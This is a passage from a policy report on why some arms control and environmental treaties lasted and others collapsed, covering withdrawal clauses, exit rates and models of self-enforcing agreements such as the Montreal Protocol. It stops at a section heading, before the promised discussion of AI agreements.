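# Why some arms control and environmental treaties lasted and others collapsed, and what that implies for agreements on AI

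## The seven treaties and what it means for a treaty to last

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Arms control treaties limit weapons or let rival states observe one another's forces. Environmental treaties limit activities that damage something states share, such as the atmosphere. No world government enforces either kind. A state can usually leave lawfully by meeting the conditions in a treaty's withdrawal clause, and a state that stays can stop complying. Some treaties have nonetheless lasted more than half a century, while others that diplomats once regarded as permanent have ended. People who propose international agreements on artificial intelligence can learn from both records.

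This report uses the Antarctic Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as examples of treaties that lasted. Its examples of treaties that states abandoned or left without practical effect are the Anti-Ballistic Missile, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces, Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Open Skies treaties.

Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Seven governments claimed parts of the continent, some of the claims overlapped, and other governments recognised none of them. The treaty's main provisions freeze the territorial claims, protect freedom of research, provide for inspections, and ban military bases, manoeuvres, nuclear tests and radioactive waste south of 60 degrees south (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

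States negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because they feared that many more countries would build nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in July 1968, and the Centre for International Law's *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* gives 5 March 1970 as the date it took effect. Five members may keep their nuclear weapons but commit to the goal of disarmament. The rest renounce such weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and all members have access to peaceful nuclear technology.

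The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out industrial chemicals that thin the ozone layer and so let more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground. Many of these chemicals were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States signed at the start but few developing countries did, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The protocol now has 198 parties and controls nearly 100 substances, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*.

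The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 bound only the United States and the Soviet Union and restricted the systems each could build to shoot down the other's long-range missiles. The reasoning was that if neither side could shield itself from retaliation, neither would gain by striking first, and neither would need extra missiles to get through the other's shield.

The same two states signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which could hit European cities with only minutes of warning.

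In November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It capped five classes of weapon between the Atlantic and the Urals: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, warplanes and combat helicopters. Negotiators wanted to take away either side's ability to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive.

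The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in March 1992, requires members to accept unarmed observation flights over their whole territory at 72 hours' notice. The observing state must give the observed state a copy of everything it collects, according to *Treaty on Open Skies*, a page by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The flights were most useful to European governments without reconnaissance satellites of their own.

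| Treaty | Signed | In force | Parties | Full years in force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic | 1959 | 1961 | 58 | 65 | In force |
| NPT | 1968 | 1970 | 191, counting North Korea | 56 | In force, with no end date |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 1989 | 198 | 37 | In force |
| ABM | 1972 | 1972 | 2 | 29 | Ended in 2002, when the United States left |
| INF | 1987 | 1988 | 2 at signature | 31 | Ended in 2019, when the United States left |
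| CFE | 1990 | 1992 | 29 | 34 | In force on paper; Russia left in 2023 and NATO members suspended it |
| Open Skies | 1992 | 2002 | 32 | 24 | In force without the United States (left 2020) and Russia (left 2021) |

Two of the membership counts involve a judgement. The figure of 191 for the NPT comes from the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* and counts every state that has ever joined. That includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, though members have never settled whether it is out. For Open Skies, The Moscow Times (2020) listed 34 full members before the United States and Russia left, which leaves 32, but NTI's page gives 33.

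### Four measures of durability

"Lasting" can mean that a treaty is still in force, that its members have stayed, that they comply with it, or that it still serves its original purpose. A treaty can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

A treaty has legal force as long as its text still binds at least two states, so this is close to a yes-or-no matter. Five of the seven treaties meet that standard. The other two, the ABM and INF treaties, depended so completely on two governments that each ended when one government withdrew.

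Counting members separates the cases hardly better. The CFE Treaty has lost one party out of 30 and Open Skies two out of 34, so they have kept 97 and 94 per cent of their members, close to the NPT's figure. But some members matter more than others. An essential party is a state whose exit ends a treaty's usefulness even if everyone else stays, and Russia was one for the CFE Treaty. The Netherlands is the treaty's depositary, the government that keeps the official record of who joins and leaves, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* reproduces the notes that governments sent when Russia left. France pointed out that Russia held a large share of the weapons the treaty limited and that its territory made up a significant part of the area it covered. Germany wrote that its own remaining duties had become largely one-sided and had lost "their most substantial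 reward".

On the day Russia's exit took effect, NATO's press service wrote that staying bound while Russia was not "would be unsustainable", as quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *NATO suspends European Conventional Armed Forces treaty after Russia's withdrawal*. The allies suspended the treaty rather than withdrawing, which France explained as a way to keep open the chance of resuming it. Belarus, Russia's ally, also suspended it, first towards Poland and the Czech Republic and then completely in June 2024.

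A hollowed-out treaty is still legally in force, but its main parties no longer apply it. When such a treaty ended depends on the measure used. Russia stopped observing the CFE Treaty in 2007. *Hard Times for Arms Control* (Miller, 2022) dates the end of Russian participation to 2015. The depositary's register dates the legal end of Russia's membership to 7 November 2023, sixteen years after Russia stopped observing the treaty.

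Open Skies is also hollow, but less so. Its quotas required the United States to accept up to 42 flights a year, and Russia and Belarus together another 42. The next largest quota was 12. Members had completed their thousandth flight by August 2013. *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reported that the remaining states met by video conference in July 2021 to work out how to continue. They can still fly over one another, but they can no longer use the treaty to observe Russia, which was the reason most of them had for owning an observation aircraft.

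Compliance is harder to establish, because it requires verification, which means gathering evidence on what a state is doing and deciding whether it amounts to a breach. The evidence may come from satellites, observation flights or inspectors, but it does not determine how governments respond. American officials concluded in 2015 that Russia was breaking the Open Skies Treaty by restricting flights over parts of its territory, and by 2017 the two countries were restricting each other's flights. Washington also accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty before leaving it. Breaches also occur in treaties that last. The IAEA's governing board has found Iran in breach of its NPT inspection agreement, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in September 2025, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. Cheating was not the central dispute in the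 end of the ABM Treaty, which President George W. Bush argued the United States no longer needed, as Time recounts.

Whether a treaty still does its job depends on what one thinks the job is. *The Purposes of Arms Control* separates three aims that negotiators have pursued, often at the same time: disarmament, which means shrinking arsenals and the institutions behind them; stability, which means limiting the weapons that make a first strike tempting; and advantage, which means holding back a dangerous rival more than oneself. People who care about stability tend to see a treaty as a fixed commitment that nobody should revise. Those who seek advantage value it for what it adds to a wider strategy, so they could regard a treaty that ended after thirty years as a success that was no longer needed. The paper uses the ABM Treaty to show how one text could serve supporters of all three aims. Saying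 that the treaty collapsed is therefore partly a judgment about which aim mattered.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty with the best record, is easier to score because its results can be measured physically. Members have phased out 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, but most of the ozone recovery that justified this work is still to come. UNEP expects the ozone layer to return to 1980 levels around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, provided compliance continues. Outside the Antarctic region, UNEP reports limited evidence since 1996 that total ozone has begun to recover.

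Antarctica remains without military bases, and no member has left the treaty, but its decision-making has become more rigid. Only 29 of the 58 parties, the consultative parties, may take decisions, and any one of them can block another party from joining them. Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all failed to gain consultative status at the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, argues that the war in Ukraine has affected a procedure that formally depends on scientific work, and that the Canadian and Belarusian applications have become linked. The Strategist, an Australian commentary site, argues that the treaty is in ill health, citing a fall in the proposals that major powers submit. The United States submitted four papers in 2024, none in 2025 and four again in 2026, while Russia went from three to two to one.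 These figures are weak evidence because such small numbers vary a good deal from year to year. Ferrada's evidence of blocked admissions is a stronger sign of strain.

The gap between the measures is widest for the NPT. Nearly every state belongs to it, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But the conferences held roughly every five years to review how members are carrying it out ended without an agreed outcome in 2015, 2022 and 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). A failed conference does not change members' legal duties, and delegates in 2026 still declared their support for the treaty. Iran's position is the more immediate threat to membership. In September a senior Iranian official said that any decision to leave would depend on Washington's behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal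 depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament were discussing the subject by November. Kommersant reports that deputies have registered bills for an exit and say they can pass one quickly if the leadership decides to leave.

### Judgements at one date

The ages in the table are a reason to be cautious about the words "lasted" and "collapsed". The ABM and INF treaties each ran for about thirty years. The Montreal Protocol, which states signed less than three months before the INF Treaty, has been in force for nearly thirty-eight, a modest lead of about seven years over the INF Treaty. The Antarctic Treaty and the NPT have outlasted the ABM and INF treaties by much more.

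A comparison at the end of 2000 would have produced quite different results. Six of the seven treaties were in force, and Open Skies was waiting for its last ratifications. The ABM Treaty was 28 years old and the Montreal Protocol was 11. In Miller's account, the ABM Treaty was widely regarded as the cornerstone of strategic arms control. An observer could reasonably have judged it the more durable of the two, but it ended eighteen months later. Today's grouping could also become outdated if Iran left the NPT, particularly if neighbouring states followed.

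### What seven chosen cases can show

The seven treaties were chosen because their outcomes are already known, which limits what anyone can infer from them. They can still rule out some simple explanations. Unlimited duration is not enough to make a treaty last, since the ABM Treaty had it and ended anyway. Hostility between Washington and Moscow cannot alone explain why treaties collapse, because both governments stayed in the Antarctic Treaty and the NPT through the same hostile years in which they left other treaties. A simple right of inspection cannot alone explain the difference either, because it exists both in treaties that lasted and in treaties that collapsed.

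These seven cases cannot show how strong any surviving explanation is, because they are few and the likely causes of survival and collapse vary together. The four treaties that failed all regulated the military balance between Russia and the West, while the three that lasted reach well beyond it. Anything peculiar to that relationship will therefore look like a cause of collapse, even if it is not.

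The four failures were not independent either. Russia's parliament justified leaving Open Skies by pointing to the American exit, complaining that Washington could still get the treaty's data from its NATO allies. Miller argues more generally that when treaties end early, governments come to see arms control as unreliable and invest less in the next agreement. If he is right, the four collapses are weaker evidence than four independent cases would be, because some of them helped cause others.

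The selection also leaves out whole classes of agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999, has never entered into force, so it could neither last nor collapse. The 2002 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia was set to expire on the day its limits took effect, and a newer treaty replaced it in 2011, before that day. Seven well-known cases cannot give a base rate for collapse, which would require a full count of treaties that entered into force and the share of them that lost an essential party.

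## What withdrawal clauses say and how often states use them

The United States left the ABM and INF treaties by giving the notice their texts required, and Russia later left the CFE and Open Skies treaties the same way. The wording of the withdrawal clauses is therefore an obvious possible cause of the four collapses, and the easiest to check because the texts are short and public.

### The law when a treaty has no clause

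The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. Article 54 lets a state leave by following the treaty's own provisions, or at any time if all the parties consent. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) explains that a state that announces an exit without meeting the treaty's conditions remains a party. It may be in breach if it stops performing its duties.

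Article 56 covers treaties that have no withdrawal clause. It presumes that members may not leave unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, a state must give twelve months' notice. The rule was a compromise. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a draft for the UN's International Law Commission in 1963, wanted to sort treaties by type. Under his scheme, states could leave alliances and trade agreements, but disarmament treaties with no withdrawal clause would continue indefinitely, as would peace treaties and border settlements. His list was not adopted, and arms control negotiators later moved far from his view by writing clauses that let states withdraw.

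Article 60 covers material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, a material breach entitles the other side to end or suspend the agreement. In a larger treaty, the remaining members can end it only by unanimous agreement, but any of them may suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes the position of every other party. That exception suits arms control, where a state that disarmed while a rival cheated may be worse off than if it had never joined.

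Article 62 lets a state plead a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties that remain. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected this plea from Hungary in a dispute with Slovakia over dams on the Danube, and held that such pleas should succeed only in exceptional cases.

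These rules do not apply directly to every treaty in this report, because the Vienna Convention does not cover treaties that its members concluded before it bound them. The Antarctic Treaty, the NPT and the ABM Treaty all predate 1980. Lawyers treat much of the Convention as customary law, which binds states even where the Convention itself does not apply. Helfer considers it unsettled whether Article 56 is customary law.

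### The seven clauses

All seven treaties replace the defaults with their own provisions. The notice period is the time between a state announcing its withdrawal and the treaty's duties ceasing to bind it.

| Treaty | Article | Grounds for leaving | Notice period | Who is told | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic | XII | An approved amendment has failed to take effect within two years | 2 years | The United States, as depositary | No review conference before 1991, then two years for the amendment to fail |
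| NPT | X | Extraordinary events have jeopardized supreme interests | 3 months | All parties and the UN Security Council | None |
| Montreal Protocol | 19 | None needed | 1 year | The UN Secretary-General, as depositary | Four years after taking on the first controls |
| ABM | XV | Extraordinary events have jeopardized supreme interests | 6 months | The other party | None |
| INF | XV | Extraordinary events have jeopardized supreme interests | 6 months | The other party | None |
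| CFE | XIX | Extraordinary events, or a large build-up of arms outside the limits | 150 days | The Netherlands, as depositary, and all parties | None |
| Open Skies | XV | None needed | 6 months | Canada or Hungary, as depositaries, and all parties | None |

Article XV of the ABM Treaty gives each side the right to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject "have jeopardized its supreme interests". This is a supreme-interests clause, the usual form in arms control. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) quotes the lawyer Abram Chayes, who pointed out in 1972 that the wording leaves the withdrawing state to decide whether the events are extraordinary, whether they relate to the treaty, and whether they endanger its supreme interests. The state must describe the events in its notice, but nobody has the authority to reject the description, whereas a judge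 can reject a claim of fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention.

Article X of the NPT uses almost the same sentence, but refers to "the supreme interests of its country". It requires three months' notice to the Security Council as well as to the other members. Some writing on the treaty, as recent as 2026, wrongly gives the period as six months, which is the notice period in the ABM and INF treaties.

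The CFE Treaty keeps the formula and adds a specific trigger. A member may also leave if another builds up weapons outside the treaty's limits "in such proportions as to pose an obvious threat to the balance of forces". The Open Skies Treaty drops the formula and provides that "A State Party shall be entitled to withdraw from this Treaty". Both treaties require the depositary to call a conference of members to discuss a withdrawal, but the conference cannot stop it. The depositary must do so within 21 days of the notice under the CFE Treaty and between 30 and 60 days after it under Open Skies.

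The Montreal Protocol also lets members withdraw without giving reasons. A member may give notice "at any time after four years of assuming the obligations" in the protocol's first set of controls, and can leave a year later.

Only the Antarctic Treaty's clause makes it hard to leave. For the first thirty years the treaty offered no ordinary exit. Since 1991 any consultative party has been able to call a conference to review it. If the conference approves an amendment by the required majorities, and the amendment has not taken effect two years later, any member may give notice and leave after two more years, at least four years after the conference. An amendment takes effect only when every consultative party has ratified it, so one party's refusal to ratify could allow any member to leave. Under Article XII, when an amendment does take effect, a non-consultative member that fails to ratify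 it within two years also counts as having withdrawn.

### What an easy exit buys and what it costs

Negotiators have good reasons to allow withdrawal. A government that cannot predict how a treaty will turn out takes a risk by joining, and an exit clause limits its loss. Helfer compares the clause to an insurance policy. More states are likely to ratify a treaty that has one, and they may accept deeper obligations than they would if they could not leave.

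Easy exit causes problems after the treaty takes effect. Members can leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, so those that would rather cooperate have less reason to spend money or give up weapons on the assumption that the treaty will continue. If a country dismantles a weapons factory under a treaty that its rival can leave in six months, it is betting that the rival will stay. Helfer concludes that drafters have to make leaving hard enough that members don't do it for selfish reasons, but not so hard that states refuse to join, or join and then cheat.

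Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, although neither organisation's founding text contained a withdrawal clause. All of them came back within a few years, and the organisations agreed to treat their absence as temporary. Scholars have read this as proof that unauthorised exit is unlawful. The departures also suggest that a ban on leaving does not keep a determined government in.

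Withdrawal is public, which gives it an advantage over secret cheating. The other members know they need to respond, and they can bargain during the notice period. For example, the United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, obtained the change it wanted in the rules on airline liability, and canceled the notice before it took effect.

Evidence on whether easy exit attracts members is mixed. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examines 619 environmental agreements and the states that signed them between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with longer notice periods, although few agreements had them. They were also more likely to sign if they had already signed agreements with the same type of clause, which the paper attributes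 to officials' preference for familiar wording. The first result doesn't fit the simple version of the insurance argument well, since longer notice makes exit harder. It makes sense if governments worry less about their own freedom to leave than about others leaving, which is a reasonable worry where the main danger is free riders (states that benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves).

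The length of notice periods fits that reading. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined 86 international agreements, 24 of them environmental, and found that longer notice tends to go with what they call enforcement problems, where each member gains by defecting while the others cooperate. According to Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, Koremenos's later book found that waiting periods, the time a new member must stay before it may give notice, are longer in treaties with commitment problems, where the danger is that a government's successors will want to leave.

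The seven treaties only partly fit the pattern. The Montreal Protocol, where free riding is the central risk, requires a four-year wait and then a year's notice. But arms control also tempts each side to cheat, and the arms control treaties here require only three to six months' notice. A likely explanation is that military planners want to be able to leave quickly if a rival breaks its limits, and will accept that the rival can leave just as quickly.

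A long withdrawal delay can outlast the government that wants to leave, but only if the timing is favourable and the parent treaty offers no faster exit. The Paris Agreement on climate bars withdrawal for three years after it enters into force and then requires at least twelve months' notice (Huikuri 2023). President Donald Trump announced an American exit in June 2017, but it could not take effect until 4 November 2020, and his successor brought the country back 107 days later. When Trump returned to office, the three-year bar had expired, so he needed to give only a year's notice, and the exit took effect in January 2026 with three years of his term left. A faster route had been available from the start, because leaving the parent climate convention also counts as leaving the Paris Agreement.

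### How often governments leave

Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, uses a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Of these agreements, 70 per cent allow withdrawal and 19 per cent have an escape clause, which temporarily releases a member from particular duties. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit.

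Helfer was the first to count how often governments use such clauses. For the 2005 article he combined records from the United Nations, the International Labour Organization, the Council of Europe and other sources into a database of withdrawals from multilateral treaties. It contains 1,547 exits notified between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications in the same years, or roughly one exit for every 21 ratifications. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, exits came to between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent of all the ratifications accumulated by then. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5 per cent) had lost at least one member. The share was 14 per cent for treaties from the first five years after the war, partly because older treaties have had more time to lose members.

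Helfer describes exit as infrequent but regular, with about one every ten days since 1975. These figures are hard to apply to arms control for two reasons. First, many of the exits are administrative. A state that ratifies an updated labour convention, for example, may automatically leave the old version, and this counts the same in the database as a superpower leaving a security treaty. Second, Helfer left out bilateral treaties, treaties without a withdrawal clause, and notices that governments took back before they took effect. The ABM and INF treaties are therefore not in the data.

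In a later, separate count based on the UN's treaty register for 1945 to 2010, Schmidt found 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties and 1,430 withdrawals. Schmidt classed 572 of the withdrawals as unilateral, meaning that one state left while the others stayed bound. The two datasets differ too much on ratifications to support a precise withdrawal rate, but in both, withdrawals are a small fraction of ratifications.

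Security treaties have had proportionally fewer exits than treaties overall. Schmidt's data include 244 of them and nine initial unilateral exits, about one for every 27 treaties, compared with one for every twelve across all subjects. The cases in this report are unusual by either standard, since three of its five multilateral treaties have lost a member, if North Korea's disputed exit from the NPT counts.

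### The price of leaving

Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, found that former treaty partners penalize governments for withdrawing, in later dealings on security, trade, human rights and the environment. The notice period is therefore not the only restraint on withdrawal.

Schmidt studied 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty unilaterally. Each case compared the treaty's remaining members with similar states that had never belonged to it, matched on trade, military and economic power, type of government and earlier cooperation with the leaver. The measure of cooperation was the number of treaties each state later joined that the leaver already belonged to. Over seven years, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer such treaties than the comparison group. For an average treaty with 25 members, this means about 339 ratifications instead of the expected 368.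 States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour.

Schmidt also repeated the analysis with the exit date moved two years earlier, to check whether relations had already soured, and found no drop. This counts against the view that an exit is only a symptom of a quarrel that would have reduced cooperation anyway. The evidence is weaker for arms control, because nine security exits are too few to analyse separately and the study excluded bilateral treaties. The penalty is also modest, and losing 29 ratifications spread over 25 countries and seven years is unlikely to deter a government that believes its supreme interests are in danger.

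Partners sometimes respond by reforming the treaty instead. In later work, Schmidt found that a state's exit speeds up reform of the treaty it left, as the remaining members adapt it to keep it working, but slows reform of other treaties they share with that state. Only a treaty that still functions without the departing state can benefit from the faster reform.

### Nearly the same words, opposite outcomes

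The wording of a withdrawal clause does not alone determine how long a treaty lasts. The NPT and the ABM Treaty both let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The ABM Treaty was stricter, requiring six months' notice rather than three, but it ended after 29 years when the United States withdrew, following notice that the president gave on his own authority. The NPT has been in force for 56 years, and only North Korea has invoked its clause.

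Other comparisons among the seven treaties support the same conclusion. The Montreal Protocol and the Open Skies Treaty both let members withdraw without giving a reason. No member has left the Montreal Protocol, while Open Skies has lost the two states whose territory mattered most to the rest. The CFE Treaty's withdrawal clause included a conference procedure and a list of grounds that the ABM Treaty's lacked, but the CFE Treaty became a hollowed-out treaty years before any state used them.

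The Antarctic Treaty is the only one of these seven treaties whose withdrawal clause could plausibly explain why it lasted, because a member cannot leave simply by deciding to. But no state has yet asked for the review conference that would make withdrawal possible, so there is little evidence of how well the clause would prevent an exit. The wording of a clause can delay an exit or determine who is notified, but it does not separate the treaties that lasted from the ones that did not.

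### How many states can end a treaty by leaving

A more promising difference between the NPT and the ABM Treaty is the number of members. The NPT still bound 190 states after North Korea left, but the ABM Treaty had only two members, so either could end it by withdrawing.

A treaty that needs several parties to stay can be unlikely to last even if each of them is very reliable. Suppose that each essential party has the same fixed chance *p* of leaving in any year, that the parties decide independently, and that the treaty ends when the first one leaves. With *n* essential parties, the chance that the treaty survives *T* years is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *nT*. If *p* is 1.5 per cent, the chance of lasting 30 years is about 64 per cent with one essential party, 40 per cent with two and 10 per cent with five.

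The 1.5 per cent is illustrative, but it is close to the rate for the ABM and INF treaties, which together ran for about 61 years and ended with two exits, or 1.6 per cent per party per year. That is probably too high as a general rate, since both treaties are in the sample because they ended.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because Washington and Moscow react to the same events and to each other. If the two governments always turned against a treaty in the same years, its chance of lasting 30 years would be 64 per cent rather than 40, the same as for a treaty with one essential party. Partial overlap would give a figure in between. The assumption of a constant yearly risk is equally doubtful, because new weapons, new governments and the end of an alliance can all raise it sharply.

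Research on international organisations gives some support to the idea that who leaves matters more than whether a state leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals in general do not cause organisations to collapse, but that the exit of a founding member can hasten an organisation's end. When an economically powerful state left, the organisation was if anything more likely to survive, often because it reformed or the state came back. These findings apply only loosely to arms control, because an organisation with a staff and a budget has more ways to adapt than a two-party arms limit.

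### Unlimited and fixed terms

A treaty can also end because its term expires. All seven treaties now have unlimited duration, but most agreements in the sample from *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book, have an end date, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones. According to *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, states choose fixed terms more often when they are more uncertain about the future, because an end date, like an exit clause, protects them if the bargain turns out badly.

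New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, shows the drawback of a fixed term. It took effect in February 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, and was to last ten years, with one extension of up to five years allowed. The two governments extended it for the full five years in February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement in place. Either side could have withdrawn on three months' notice by citing its supreme interests, but neither did.

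To leave a treaty with no end date, a government has to give notice, state its reasons and accept the blame. A fixed-term treaty ends if either side does nothing, and renewing it takes the agreement of both, possibly when relations are at their worst. Still, New START is weak evidence that expiry dates cause treaties to fail. Inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation, so the treaty would probably have been barely functioning by 2026 even without an expiry date.

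The NPT began with a design between the two. Article X required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect, where a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The conference could not choose to let the treaty lapse at that point, and the majority's choice bound all members. In 1995, members used this procedure to extend the treaty indefinitely.

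### The newest exits

The most recent wave of withdrawals has been from humanitarian arms treaties, which ban weapons because of the harm they do to civilians. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines requires a state that leaves to send the other members, the depositary and the Security Council "a full explanation of the reasons motivating this withdrawal". The withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the state is then involved in an armed conflict, when the conflict ends.

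Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland in July and Poland in August. Their exits took effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their security. In March 2025 Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the convention on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area.

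None of the five was an essential party in the sense used here, and the landmine convention still binds more than 150 states. Russia, the state these governments fear, never joined, so it was free to use landmines and did not have to match their restraint. Their withdrawal also fits a pattern that Schmidt builds into the study's design, in which one exit makes others more likely. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawal in a joint statement in March 2025.

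The rule on armed conflict may have hastened these withdrawals, because a government that expects a war has to leave at least six months before the fighting starts or fight under the ban. Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave on those terms. In July 2025 it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation, a step the convention does not provide for.

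## How the Montreal Protocol made membership pay

A member of the Montreal Protocol can leave on a year's notice without giving a reason, yet none has done so. The economist Scott Barrett argues that states would stay in a treaty nobody can force them to keep if it is self-enforcing. In a self-enforcing treaty, no member would do better by leaving or cheating, and the others would want to carry out any punishment they threaten.

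### Why most environmental treaties stay small

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) starts with N identical states that each decide whether to cut their pollution. In the simplest version of the model, a state gains b from every cut that any state makes, including its own, and loses c by making its own cut. A state that cuts alone is worse off because b is less than c, but all states are better off if everyone cuts because c is less than Nb.

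Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are 100 states, that each state's cut gives every state a benefit b of 1, and that cutting costs a state c, or 3.5. If four states agree to cut, each receives 4 and pays 3.5, a gain of 0.5. If one of them left, the other three would each pay 3.5 to receive 3, so they would stop cutting and the state that left would lose its gain of 0.5. A fifth state would pay 3.5 to add only 1 to its own benefit, so it stays out and receives 4 without paying. The treaty therefore settles at four members. In general, membership settles at the smallest whole number greater than c/b.

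If all 100 states cut, each would gain 96.5, for a total of 9,650. The four-member treaty produces a total gain of 386, or 4 per cent of that.

The members of a 100-state treaty could threaten to abandon it if anyone left, but nobody would believe them, because the remaining 99 would still gain 95.5 each by continuing to cut and nothing by stopping. They would renegotiate and carry on, and the leaver would know this in advance. Barrett's theory differed from earlier ones mainly in requiring that the punishing states not prefer, as a group, to overlook the offence.

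In the model, a treaty can hold many members only if c is large relative to b, and then cooperation is worth little. In one of Barrett's examples, 150 states can all sustain a treaty in which b is 1 and c is 149, but each gives up 149 to receive 150. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) had reached a similarly discouraging result with two other models. The 1998 model ignores the large differences in size and exposure among real states, so it is better at explaining why free riding is hard to stop than at predicting how many states will join a particular treaty.

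Cheating is a smaller problem than leaving. At worst, a member that cheats behaves as if it had left, so a punishment strong enough to prevent departures will also prevent violations. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* gives an example from the Montreal Protocol. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members signaled that they might restrict its trade, and their threat worked.

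### What a trade ban changes

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) studies what happens when states make trade conditional on contributing to a shared benefit such as a stable climate. The paper uses tariffs, but a complete ban on trade between members and outsiders shows the effect more simply.

Let each trading partner be worth g to a state, and let k be the number of other states that have already joined. A state that joins can trade with those k members but loses the N − 1 − k outsiders. A state that stays out keeps the outsiders and loses the members. Joining pays if

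b(k + 1) − c + gk > bk + g(N − 1 − k),

which simplifies to

k > (N − 1)/2 + (c − b)/(2g).

With the same illustrative numbers and g at 0.05, the right-hand side is 49.5 + 25 = 74.5, so a state is better off joining once 75 others have.

| Other members | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.50 | 4.95 |
| 50 | 50.00 | 52.45 |
| 74 | 75.20 | 75.25 |
| 75 | 76.25 | 76.20 |
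| 99 | 101.45 | 99.00 |

Below this tipping point members want to leave, and above it outsiders want to join, so the treaty ends up with either everyone or no one. Without the ban, a state that left a treaty of all 100 states would be 2.5 better off. With the ban, it would also lose trade worth 4.95, leaving it 2.45 worse off.

The ban also adds a risk. The earlier four-member treaty would no longer hold, because each member would give up trade worth 4.8 with 96 outsiders to gain only 0.5. If g were below about 0.025, even the hundredth state would be better off staying out.

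An entry-into-force threshold, the number of ratifications a treaty needs before it binds anyone, removes most of the risk of joining early. Suppose the treaty in the example takes effect only at 76 ratifications. The first state to ratify gives up nothing while it waits, even if the other 75 never ratify. Once the treaty takes effect, each member has 75 partners and prefers to stay, and the 24 remaining states prefer to join.

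Barrett and Dannenberg tested this kind of choice with groups of players in a laboratory. Under one rule, a single player's vote was enough to link trade to the shared benefit for the whole group. Under the other, linking needed a majority as large as the tipping point. Groups tried linking more often under the first rule, but they succeeded more often and ended up better off overall under the second. In Barrett and Dannenberg's theory, if outsiders can retaliate with tariffs, linking is less likely to help, and even where it could, states may fail to coordinate on the better outcome.

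### The protocol's trade rules

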